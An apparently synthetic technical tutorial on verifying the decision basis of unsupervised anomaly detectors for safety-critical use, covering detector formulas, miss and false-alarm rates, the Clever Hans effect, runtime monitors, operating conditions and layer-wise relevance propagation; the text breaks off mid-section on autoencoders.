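# Verifying what an unsupervised anomaly detector responds to before safety-critical use

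## What an unsupervised anomaly detector computes and why its reasons matter

An unsupervised anomaly detector is a computer model that learns what ordinary data look like, either from unlabelled examples or from normal examples alone, and then gives each new input an anomaly score, a number for how unusual it is. If the score passes a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Manufacturers run such detectors on photographs of parts to find scratches and missing components. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists many other uses, including finding faults in industrial machines, detecting intruders on computer networks and diagnosing disease from medical images.

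Detectors also work inside other AI systems. The vision network of a driverless car is reliable only on images like those it learned from, and a detector can check incoming images for ones that differ. A detector used this way is a runtime monitor, a component that checks another system during operation and triggers a safe response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews this use in safety-critical systems, whose failure can harm people or the environment or cause large economic losses. The unusual inputs it describes are often mundane, such as a blurred camera image, more fog than the designers planned for, or night scenes given to a network trained only on daytime ones.

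In all these jobs, a missed anomaly is the dangerous error. Whether a detector will miss one depends on its decision basis, the properties of the input that determine the score. A detector can classify every test image correctly by relying on something irrelevant, such as camera noise, and then miss real faults once the noise changes.

### From normal data to an alarm

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly in terms of probability. Suppose normal data follow some distribution with density $p^+(x)$. The anomalies are then the inputs that this distribution makes improbable:

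$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau'\}$$

for some small cut-off $\tau'$. Outside a few settings, such as those with a known physical law, nobody knows $p^+$. The detector has to estimate it from training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, or estimate something simpler that ranks inputs in roughly the same order. The method rests on an assumption that normal data crowd into a small part of the space of possible inputs. Anomalies may lie anywhere else.

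Unsupervised detectors are appealing mainly because training them requires no examples of faults. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* that a factory can easily photograph good parts, but that specifying every possible defect is costly and complicated. However, the "normal" data may include some abnormal cases. For example, a machine may already have begun to wear out while engineers were recording what they took to be healthy behaviour. The more such cases the training data contains, the more the learned boundary shifts to include them.

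To set the threshold $\tau$, the developer usually scores some normal inputs and picks the value that a chosen share of them, say 1%, exceed. The detector then raises an alarm for an input $x$ if its anomaly score $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$. If a few labelled faults exist, the developer can instead set the threshold by weighing the consequences of a missed fault against those of a false alarm.

### How the main families compute a score

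**Distance and density.** The most direct approach keeps the training examples and measures how far a new input lies from them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, study a detector of this kind, which they call D2Neighbors:

$$s(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \|x - x_j\|^2$$

The soft minimum is a smooth version of the minimum in which the smallest distances count most. An input is unusual if even its closest normal examples are far away.

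Kernel density estimation (KDE) puts a small bell-shaped bump on every training example and averages the bumps into an estimate of the density. The score is the negative logarithm of that estimate:

$$s(x) = -\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\gamma \|x - x_j\|^2\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how narrow the bumps are, and an input is unusual if few bumps reach it. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a soft minimum, so KDE is equivalent to a nearest-neighbour detector up to a scale factor and a constant.

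The one-class support vector machine (SVM) skips the density and learns a boundary. It maps the data into a new space of features $\phi_k(x)$ and looks for a plane, given by a direction $w$ and an offset $\rho$, that separates the training examples from the origin by the widest margin:

$$s(x) = \rho - \langle w, \phi_k(x)\rangle = \rho - \sum_j a_j\, k(x_j, x)$$

In the second form, $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the weights $a_j$ are nonzero only for training examples on or beyond the boundary. The detector flags inputs that are not similar enough to those examples as unusual.

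**Reconstruction.** An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder $e$ squeezes the input into a short code and the decoder $d$ tries to rebuild the input from it. Training minimises the rebuilding error on normal data, and the same error then serves as the score:

$$s(x) = \|x - d(e(x))\|^2$$

Ideally, the two networks rebuild normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The code needs to be short because a code of unlimited length could let the networks copy any input perfectly, including its faults.

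**Deep one-class.** Here a single neural network $\phi$ maps each input to a point, and training pulls the points for normal inputs towards a fixed centre $c$:

$$s(x) = \|\phi(x) - c\|^2$$

The detector treats an input as unusual if the network maps it far from the centre $c$. A network that maps every input to $c$ would satisfy the training objective perfectly but be useless, so developers have to prevent this, for instance by freezing features that the network learned on another task.

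**Patch memory.** PatchCore, the method that Roth and colleagues introduced, begins with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It takes features from the network's middle layers, because the deepest ones are too specialised in recognising ImageNet's own categories. It describes each small patch of every normal image by these features, smoothed over neighbouring patches, and stores the descriptions in a memory bank $M$. To save time it then thins the bank, keeping a subset that still covers the whole range. A new image gets the score of its strangest patch:

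$$s(x) = \max_k \min_{u \in M} \|\phi_k(x) - u\|$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ describes patch $k$. One odd patch is enough to make the image unusual. (The full version also raises the score when the nearest stored patch is itself a rare one.) PatchCore reached an AUROC, a measure explained below, of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, a benchmark of 5,354 images in 15 categories of industrial objects and textures. Researchers are still extending the design: *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) presents a variant that takes account of how features vary together and can handle streaming data.

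**Isolation Forest.** This method, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed in 2008, uses neither distances nor densities. It takes a random sample of $m$ training points, picks a feature at random, cuts the sample at a random value of that feature, and repeats the process on each piece until the points stand alone or the tree reaches a height limit. Points far from the crowd need fewer cuts. If $h(x)$ is the number of cuts on the way to $x$ in one tree, and $E[h(x)]$ its average over many trees, then

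$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(m)}$$

where $c(m)$ is the average number of cuts to expect in a sample of that size. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly and scores well below 0.5 a normal point. Large numbers of irrelevant features weaken the method, since most random cuts then fall on features that have nothing to do with the fault.

Apart from Isolation Forest's, these formulas have much in common. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) shows that KDE, autoencoders and deep one-class models all fit one scheme: extract features (a step only the deep model needs), compute distances to a template of normality, and pool the distances if there are several. The template may be the stored data, a reconstruction or a centre point. A squared distance adds up differences over all the features and has no term that separates the differences that matter to an inspector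 from the rest.

### Measuring the errors

Imagine a test on 1,000 parts, 100 of them faulty, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty part | 90 | 10 |
| Sound part | 45 | 855 |

The miss rate is the share of true anomalies that the detector fails to flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct, 90 out of 135) with recall (the share of anomalies that the detector catches, 90 out of 100) by taking their harmonic mean:

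$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 90}{2 \times 90 + 45 + 10} \approx 0.77$$

F1 depends heavily on how common faults are. If the same detector runs on a production line where only 100 parts in 100,000 are faulty, its miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same, but it raises 4,995 false alarms and only 90 correct ones, and F1 drops to about 0.03. A benchmark with many faults can therefore make a detector look far more usable than it will be where faults are rare.

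AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold. It also does not depend on how common anomalies are, which makes it the usual measure for comparing detectors. Ruff and colleagues warn that it can make a detector look too good when anomalies are very rare, and suggest also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve.

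AUROC has another weakness for safety work because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a change of camera lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but faults that used to exceed the fixed threshold now fall below it. A team that tracks only AUROC would not notice, so the miss rate at the threshold in use is the better figure to track.

A medical example from Ruff and colleagues illustrates these measures and shows how easily something irrelevant can dominate a score. They trained a one-class SVM to detect thyroid disease from 3,772 patient records with six measurements each, 93 of them from patients with the disease. Because missing a sick patient is worse than ordering another test for a healthy one, they chose settings that would put about 15% of people on the wrong side of the boundary. Their first attempt reached an AUROC of only 83.9% on validation data,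 because the measurements with the widest numerical ranges dominated the distances. Rescaling the measurements raised the validation AUROC to 98.6%. On the final test, the detector had a false alarm rate of 14.8% and missed no sick patients, although the test set can have contained only about 28. Before the rescaling, the units of measurement had been part of the decision basis. The poor validation result revealed this problem, but a wrong decision basis is harder to notice when the detector performs well.

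### The Clever Hans effect

That case is named after Hans, a horse that the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof. An official commission concluded in 1904 that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse under changed conditions.

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports 102 trials in which the horse Hans wore large blinders. When Hans could see the questioner, 89% of his answers were right. In the 35 trials where he certainly could not, he got only two right. He was reacting to the questioner's head movements. People unknowingly bent slightly forward after posing a problem and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. A questioner could make Hans respond at will by giving these signs on purpose, and could make him fail by suppressing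 them.

An earlier round of trials, with smaller blinders, nearly hid Hans's reliance on visual signs. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen past the edge of the blinders, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as ones in which the horse saw nothing. Counting them that way raises the success rate without sight from 24% to a little over half, which makes Hans seem able to manage without visual signs.

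A Clever Hans effect occurs when a model reaches a correct output through irrelevant features of the input. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Kauffmann and colleagues then found it in anomaly detectors for images in 2020 and again in 2024. Ruff and colleagues describe a case in which KDE had the highest AUROC of nine detectors on photographs of wood, but its score for a stained board came mostly from the grain rather than the stain.

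### Why accuracy on held-out data does not reveal it

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, examples they kept back from training. These usually come from the same cameras, the same image-processing software and the same few weeks of production as the training data, so they contain the same artefacts.

Suppose a detector's score is a sum of squared pixel differences. Sensor noise adds about 10 to every image's score, and a scratch adds 3. Undamaged parts score around 10 and scratched parts around 13, so the developer sets the threshold at 12. The detector makes no mistakes on held-out images, but more than three quarters of a scratched part's score comes from noise. If the factory then buys a better camera that reduces the noise contribution to 5, scratched parts score around 8, below the threshold, and the detector passes all of them. Cross-validation, in which developers repeat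 the test with a different slice of the data held out each time, would not have revealed this problem, because every slice contains the old camera's noise.

Better test data would help only up to a point, because nobody can collect every kind of anomaly. Kauffmann and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper that since a data point can be anomalous in so many ways, a score on some set of labelled anomalies can badly overestimate or underestimate how well a detector works. The usual ways of building a test set all leave gaps. Some researchers treat one category in a labelled image set as normal and the rest as anomalous, which leaves out subtle flaws within a category. Others add artificial damage to normal images, but this may not look like real damage. Collecting real faults is best, but the collected faults may vary much less than future ones.

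The same paper shows how much depends on the choice. The researchers trained a KDE detector on handwritten digits and tested it separately on fifteen kinds of corruption. Its AUROC was 100% for added stripes and for changed brightness, 98% for impulse noise, and 8% for a blur like that of frosted glass. The last result is far worse than chance, because the detector nearly always scored a blurred digit as more normal than a clean one. A developer who tested only on stripes, brightness changes and noise would have judged the detector nearly perfect.

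### Why missing labels make the problem harder

A classifier can also learn Clever Hans strategies, typically when an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with one of the labels in the training data. But if a feature varies independently of the labels, relying on it doesn't help the classifier and often causes errors, so training tends to reduce its influence. An unsupervised detector has no labels to provide this correction. It learns what varies in normal data, without any information about which departures from normal an engineer would call a fault.

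For this reason Kauffmann and colleagues trace the effect in detectors mainly to the structure of the models and much less to coincidences in the data. KDE is their clearest case. In data with very many features, such as images, the distances from an input to the various training examples tend to become nearly equal. Write $d_j = \|x - x_j\|^2$ for these distances and $\bar d$ for their average. When every $\gamma(d_j - \bar d)$ is small, the approximation $\exp(-t) \approx 1 - t$ applies, the deviations from the average cancel in the sum, and the score (divided by $\gamma$) reduces to

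$$s(x) \approx \bar d + \text{constant} = \|x - \bar x\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of all the training images. KDE in effect compares each new image with the average image, pixel by pixel, and gives every pixel the same weight. Wood grain that differs from the average counts as much as a hole. This probably explains the 8% as well, since blurring a digit smooths it and so tends to bring it closer to the average. More normal images would only give a more precise average. They would not teach the detector to ignore grain.

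Other families of detector have different weak points, so the argument does not apply unchanged to PatchCore. Its features come from a network trained on labelled, ordinary photographs for a different purpose. Those features may be insensitive to some kinds of irrelevant variation, but the developer has to check whether these include the kinds that matter in a particular factory.

The missing labels also make the detector harder to check. With only normal data, a team can measure the false alarm rate precisely, but it cannot measure the miss rate, because that requires real anomalies. Ruff and colleagues cite several studies in which adding a handful of labelled anomalies to the training data clearly improved detection. They also caution that labelled anomalies rarely represent everything that could go wrong, since anything abnormal counts as an anomaly, including faults nobody has seen yet.

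## Setting the requirements the detector must meet

A requirement should limit how often a detector misses faults and raises false alarms, and specify the conditions under which those limits apply. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the requirement as a target false alarm rate at a given detection rate, because developers cannot test against a vague demand for robustness. Safety engineers derive these numbers from the harm each kind of error can cause.

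In an invented example, a factory makes a million brake discs a year and photographs each one before it leaves. About 1 disc in 10,000 is cracked, or about 100 a year. An unsupervised detector trained on photographs of sound discs scores each image, and an inspector re-examines every disc the detector flags.

### From a hazard to a miss rate

A cracked disc can break under hard braking and kill someone. A false alarm here costs only a few minutes of an inspector's time. (That is not true everywhere: a driverless car that brakes for an object that isn't there may cause a crash.)

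Suppose the factory's safety engineers accept at most one cracked disc on the road every two years. There is also another safeguard. A later test, which strikes each disc and records how it rings, catches half of the cracked discs that the camera misses. If the factory makes $N$ discs a year, a share $\pi$ of them are cracked, the detector misses a share $m$ of those, and the ring test misses a share $q$ of what remains, then the number of cracked discs reaching cars each year is

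$$N \pi m q = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times m \times 0.5 = 50m$$

To keep this at or below 0.5, the detector's miss rate must be at most 1%. The weak point is $q$, because it covers only the cracks that the camera missed. If both checks often miss hairline cracks, $q$ could be close to 1 even though the ring test catches half of all cracks. The permitted miss rate would then drop to 0.5%.

The same assumption matters in larger systems. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) assess a detection system for driverless freight trains. The system has three independent modules, each with two detection channels. They calculate that its hazard rate becomes acceptable for some uses under the stated assumptions.

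Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a performance requirement in full for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area closed to aircraft. Its neural network learned from labelled images to detect No Entry signs, but the arithmetic would be the same for an unsupervised detector. Pilots also watch for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 flight hours. After analysing everything that could cause this failure, Pai allows the sign-detecting component $4 \times 10^{-4}$ failures per flight, then halves this figure because a flight encounters two such signs on average.

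The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability $p$, independently of the others, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i} < 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

This holds for $p$ up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the limit at 0.1. So a network that misses the sign in one image in ten can be part of a component that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000.

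However, consecutive images show almost the same scene, so their errors are not independent. Pai acknowledges this and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement, but that engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated images. If whatever caused a miss in one image caused it in all twelve, the component would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target. A wrong decision basis can produce such repeated errors, which is one reason to find out why a detector misses things as well as how often.

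Pai calls the method an initial one. It leaves out false detections, which makes the requirements too optimistic. Pai also found no earlier work that systematically derived a model's performance targets from system safety objectives, and current aviation guidance does not explain how to do it. So linking a measured miss rate to the safety of a whole system still depends heavily on assumptions that each project has to defend.

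### What rare faults do to the alarms

Suppose the brake disc detector just meets its 1% miss rate and also has a false alarm rate of 1%. In a year it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked disc | 99 | 1 |
| Sound disc | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. The inspectors get about 40 alarms a day over 250 working days, and roughly one alarm every two and a half days is a real crack.

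For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lets more cracks through unless the scores of cracked and sound discs hardly overlap. Since the hazard determines the acceptable miss rate, the factory should choose the highest threshold that keeps misses within 1%. Showing that a threshold meets this limit requires testing many cracked discs. The factory should then check whether its inspectors can handle the alarms. If they can't, it needs a better detector or a cheap second test for flagged discs.

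The inspectors can miss cracks too, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern to novices. If the inspectors missed 30% of the cracks among the flagged discs, about 30 of the 99 would leave the factory, and the combined miss rate would be 31%. These figures are only an illustration, since an inspector holding a single disc may do better than someone searching a cluttered image, but the requirement has to cover the detector and the inspectors together.

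Frequent false alarms may also make people stop responding. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) reports that designers set alarm thresholds low to avoid misses, and operators then respond more slowly or less often. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. But the evidence is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, and some earlier driving studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. A factory would have to measure how its own inspectors respond.

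The factory could partly remedy this by mixing known cracked discs into the inspectors' work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the added trials, so the planted discs should have cracks like the real ones. The factory could also use the planted discs to keep a running estimate of its inspectors' miss rate.

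### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

The factory wants to find cracks, but the detector measures how unusual an image is. A new supplier's stamp is unusual but harmless, while a dangerous hairline crack may change fewer pixels than ordinary variation in the machining marks. Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers equate unfamiliarity with danger, judging how safe a detector is by how well it recognises unfamiliar data. They point out that a system may handle an unfamiliar situation safely, although its developers can no longer guarantee that it will.

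Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the purpose of a runtime monitor is to catch the main network's errors. Many researchers instead test how well a monitor separates images like the training data from images unlike it, which they call out-of-distribution. The network often classifies unfamiliar images correctly, and rejecting these makes the system less available without making it safer. The network also makes mistakes on familiar images, and a monitor that accepts all familiar images misses these mistakes.

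There is also no clear point at which an image becomes out-of-distribution. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Someone would have to choose the cut-off between "normal" and "too bright", but wherever the true label is known, it can be used to check whether the network's answer is wrong.

To see how much this matters, they paired each of three ordinary image sets with nine out-of-distribution sets and ran the resulting 27 tests on two networks. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on deliberate attacks and on images that were blurred, pixelated or changed in brightness. They also compared six real monitors,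 whose ranking changed with the definition of success.

The 7% may well underestimate the figure in real use, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. If half of the inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 95% of the errors. If 1 in 100 inputs is unfamiliar, the detector catches 17%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

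### Three kinds of monitor on a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this distinction on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They then added three monitors:

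- An operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and angle with the permitted landing approach.
- An input monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. This is a simple unsupervised anomaly detector.
- A model monitor compares values from the network's last layer with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

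The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The monitors changed the outcome as follows, with all figures as percentages of all test images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

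The input monitor caught 20% of the network's errors and rejected 19% of its correct results. A monitor that rejected images at random would have done about as well, so on these images an unusual appearance was almost no help in predicting whether the network was wrong. The model monitor caught about as many errors while rejecting only 8% of the correct results. The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, because they tended to catch different ones, but they rejected 39% of the correct results.

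The results changed when the researchers damaged the images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The network was wrong on 82% of images under the heaviest noise. The input monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, while the model monitor missed 94% of the errors. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate to 39%, yet the input monitor missed about 85% of these errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use. Their images were synthetic, so the exact rates may not apply to real flights.

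### Stating the operating conditions

A miss rate means little without the conditions it applies to, which are written down in the operational design domain (ODD). The landing system's ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings that is fully visible in the image, clear daylight, no fog or rain, and an aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, within set limits on its path and angle. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the original training images met the limits on position and angle. They could not check the weather condition because the dataset did not record it. An ODD should therefore also include a method for measuring each condition during operation.

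For the brake discs, the ODD might specify the disc models, the camera and lens, the range of lamp brightness, the line speed and the version of the image-resizing software. The software version is easy to forget, but it matters because an update can change every image slightly.

The detector should meet the required miss rate in each important condition, because an average can hide a high miss rate in one of them. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) split an operational design domain into situations such as "rainy, night" and counted successes and failures in each. Their road-image network detected 65% of 24,650 people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, the true rate in that fog is very uncertain, and they suggest collecting more data or restricting use in such conditions.

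A threshold that works in one condition may also fail in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this for networks that detect cars with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They chose thresholds that limited the share of wrong detections in one condition and reused them in another. When they counted individual frames, the share of wrong detections exceeded some of the limits when thresholds from near distance and clear weather were reused at far distance and in rain. The AUROC did not fall in rain, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. However, frames from one recording are not independent, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recordings, they had too few to tell whether the thresholds failed.

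### Three lists to write before testing

The team should also write down what the detector ought to respond to, before anyone sees what it does respond to. Once engineers have seen which pixels raise the score, it is easy for them to find a reason why those pixels make sense. For the brake discs, the lists might begin like this:

| Must respond to | Must ignore (nuisance factors) | Known failure cases |
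|---|---|---|
| Cracks at the rim or between bolt holes | Lamp brightness within 10% of normal | Cracked discs that customers returned |
| Missing or misplaced holes | Sensor noise and image resizing | Discs that engineers cracked on a test rig |
| Pores wider than 0.5 mm | Machining marks and supplier stamps | Images with simulated hairline cracks |

Each nuisance factor needs a limit. Slight blur should not change the verdict, but heavy blur can hide a crack, and then the right response is to reject the image and take another. The corruptions in the landing study (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise) are a reasonable starting point for the second list. People who work on the line can add others, such as oil films or a flickering lamp.

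The known failure cases need the most care. A cracked disc that a customer returned is also worn and rusty, so a detector trained on new discs could flag it without responding to the crack. For each case, the team should record where the disc came from and how else it differs from a normal one, and if possible add a similarly worn disc without a crack for comparison.

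## Tracing an anomaly score back to the input

Once a team has listed what its detector must respond to and must ignore, it has to find out what the detector does respond to. One way is attribution, which divides a single anomaly score among the features of the input, such as pixels or sensor readings. If $R_i$ is the share of feature $i$, then ideally

$$\sum_i R_i = s(x)$$

so that the shares account for the whole score. If most of a cracked brake disc's score came from machining marks, for example, that would be a Clever Hans effect.

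The methods below derive the shares from the detector's own formula, so they need access to its internals. The seemingly simpler method of nudging each feature slightly and measuring the change in the score explains how the score varies, not why it is high, as Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) point out in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*. Suppose normal temperatures cluster around 0 and 10 degrees. Between the clusters, the score peaks at 5, the reading furthest from normal. A small nudge there barely changes the score, so temperature would appear hardly to matter.

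Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the anomaly score backwards through the model one layer at a time, dividing the amount that reaches each layer among that layer's inputs.

### Rewriting a detector as layers

Researchers designed LRP for neural networks, and many anomaly detectors are not neural networks. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon solved this for the one-class SVM by rewriting its formula as a small network. In their 2020 paper, Kauffmann and colleagues extended the idea to the three-part scheme of features, distances and pooling. PatchCore's formula has the same parts, although its pooling has two steps:

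| Detector | Features | Distances | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE, D2Neighbors | Raw input | To each training example | Soft minimum |
| One-class SVM | Raw input | To each example with a nonzero weight | Soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | Raw input | To the reconstruction | None |
| Deep one-class | Network output | To the centre | None |
| PatchCore | Network features of each patch | To each stored patch | Minimum over stored patches, then maximum over the image |

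The one-class SVM's score needs an adjustment before it can be traced back to the input. The usual score is $\rho - \sum_j a_j k(x_j, x)$, where $k$ measures similarity. As an input moves away from the normal data, every similarity falls towards zero and the score levels off at $\rho$, so it no longer reflects how unusual the input is. The 2018 paper instead uses $-\log \sum_j a_j k(x_j, x)$, which keeps growing. The two scores rank inputs in the same order, so a matching threshold produces the same alarms.

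Kauffmann and colleagues also argue in that paper that inputs judged normal need a different kind of explanation. If an input coincides with a training example, a list of the most similar training examples can explain why it is normal, but no feature can. Such a list could help explain why a detector passed a cracked disc, since the most similar training images may include one with a crack that nobody noticed.

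### The two LRP rules for distance-based detectors

As before, $d_j = \|x - x_j\|^2$ is the squared distance from the input to training example $j$. D2Neighbors computes its soft minimum as

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n e^{-\gamma d_j}\right)$$

which is the KDE score divided by $\gamma$. LRP first divides this score among the training examples and then divides each example's part among the features.

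The rule for the soft minimum comes from deep Taylor decomposition. This method picks a reference point where a layer's output is zero, then uses the layer's slopes there to work out how much each input contributed. For the soft minimum, it takes three steps:

1. Subtract $s$ from every distance. The soft minimum then falls by exactly $s$, to zero, which gives the reference point.
2. Find how steeply the soft minimum rises with each distance. The slope for $d_j$ is the weight
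$$p_j = \frac{e^{-\gamma d_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\gamma d_l}}$$
Subtracting the same amount from every distance does not change these weights.
3. Multiply each slope by the amount subtracted, which is $s$. Training example $j$ therefore receives
$$R_j = p_j\, s(x)$$

The weights add up to 1, so the parts add up to the score. The nearest examples receive the largest parts because they determine the minimum.

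The squared-distance rule then divides each part among the features. Since $d_j$ is a sum of squared differences, each feature receives a share in proportion to its own term:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - x_{ji})^2}{d_j}\, R_j$$

Software adds a tiny constant to $d_j$ in case the input coincides with a training example. The rule also treats the weights $p_j$ as fixed, which is an approximation because they too depend on the input. The researchers justify this for large $\gamma$, when one training example dominates, so the shares are less certain when many examples have similar weights.

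These shares are never negative, so no feature can count as evidence that the input is normal. They also do not show whether a pixel was too bright or too dark, so an engineer has to look at the underlying differences to find out. A feature can receive a share for being absent, which is useful for faults such as a missing bolt hole. When the 2018 study trained a one-class SVM on online comments, part of the score of unusual comments came from the absence of common words such as "the".

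### A worked example

Take an input $x = (3, 1)$, two training examples $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The squared distances are $9 + 1 = 10$ and $0 + 4 = 4$, so the score is

$$s = -2 \log\frac{e^{-5} + e^{-2}}{2} \approx 5.29$$

The two rules divide it like this:

| | Example (0, 0) | Example (3, 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 10 | 4 | |
| Weight | 0.047 | 0.953 | 1 |
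| Part of the score | 0.251 | 5.038 | 5.289 |
| Feature 1 receives | 0.226 | 0 | 0.226 |
| Feature 2 receives | 0.025 | 5.038 | 5.063 |

Feature 1 receives about 4% of the score, which makes sense because the input differs from its nearest normal example only in feature 2.

(The 2020 paper leaves out the division by $n$ inside the logarithm. The score would then be 3.90, but the percentages would not change.)

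### How the bandwidth changes the reasons

A small $\gamma$ means a wide bandwidth, or wide bumps around the training examples. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, both weights approach one half and the score approaches the average distance, 7. Each training example then accounts for 3.5. Feature 1 accounts for nine tenths of the $(0, 0)$ part, or 3.15, so its share of the score rises from 4% to 45%.

Changing $\gamma$ changes the detector itself, not just its explanation. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a small increase in feature 1 raises the score at a rate of about 0.3 per unit, while an increase in feature 2 lowers it at a rate of 3.7. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the rates become 3 and 1. A wide bandwidth (small $\gamma$) makes the detector compare the input with both near and distant examples, so it penalises differences that are normal among the nearest ones.

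Developers usually choose the bandwidth without considering which features ought to matter. The 2020 study used the value that made held-out normal data most probable. In their 2024 study, Kauffmann and colleagues chose it so that the average perplexity, roughly the number of training examples that share the weight, was a quarter of the training set size. With 200 normal images, about 50 would share the weight. A team could therefore compute attributions at several bandwidths, compare them with its lists, and check the miss rate at each. At a very narrow bandwidth, however, the score depends on the peculiarities of a single training image.

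The 45% also depends on the LRP rule. In the limit the soft minimum becomes an ordinary average, and the 2020 paper has a separate rule for averages, which it uses to explain a combination of several detectors. That rule divides the score in proportion to the distances, giving 5 to $(0, 0)$ and 2 to $(3, 3)$. Feature 1 then receives 4.5 of the 7, or 64%. Both divisions add up to the full score, but they use different reference points. The proportional rule sets every distance to zero, while the other rule subtracts the same amount from each. A team should therefore record which rule it used and should not draw strong conclusions from moderate differences between percentages.

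A simpler alternative uses only the squared differences from the nearest training example. For $(3, 1)$ this gives feature 1 none of the score, which is close to the 4% above. However, a feature's share can jump when the nearest example changes. The point $(2, 1)$ is equally far from both training examples, and the share of feature 1 is 80% after a tiny step towards $(0, 0)$ but 20% after a tiny step towards $(3, 3)$. With the soft-minimum rule, the share changes smoothly between the two.

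### The autoencoder's error map

An autoencoder seems to need no special method. Its score is already a sum over features,

$$s(x) = \sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2$$

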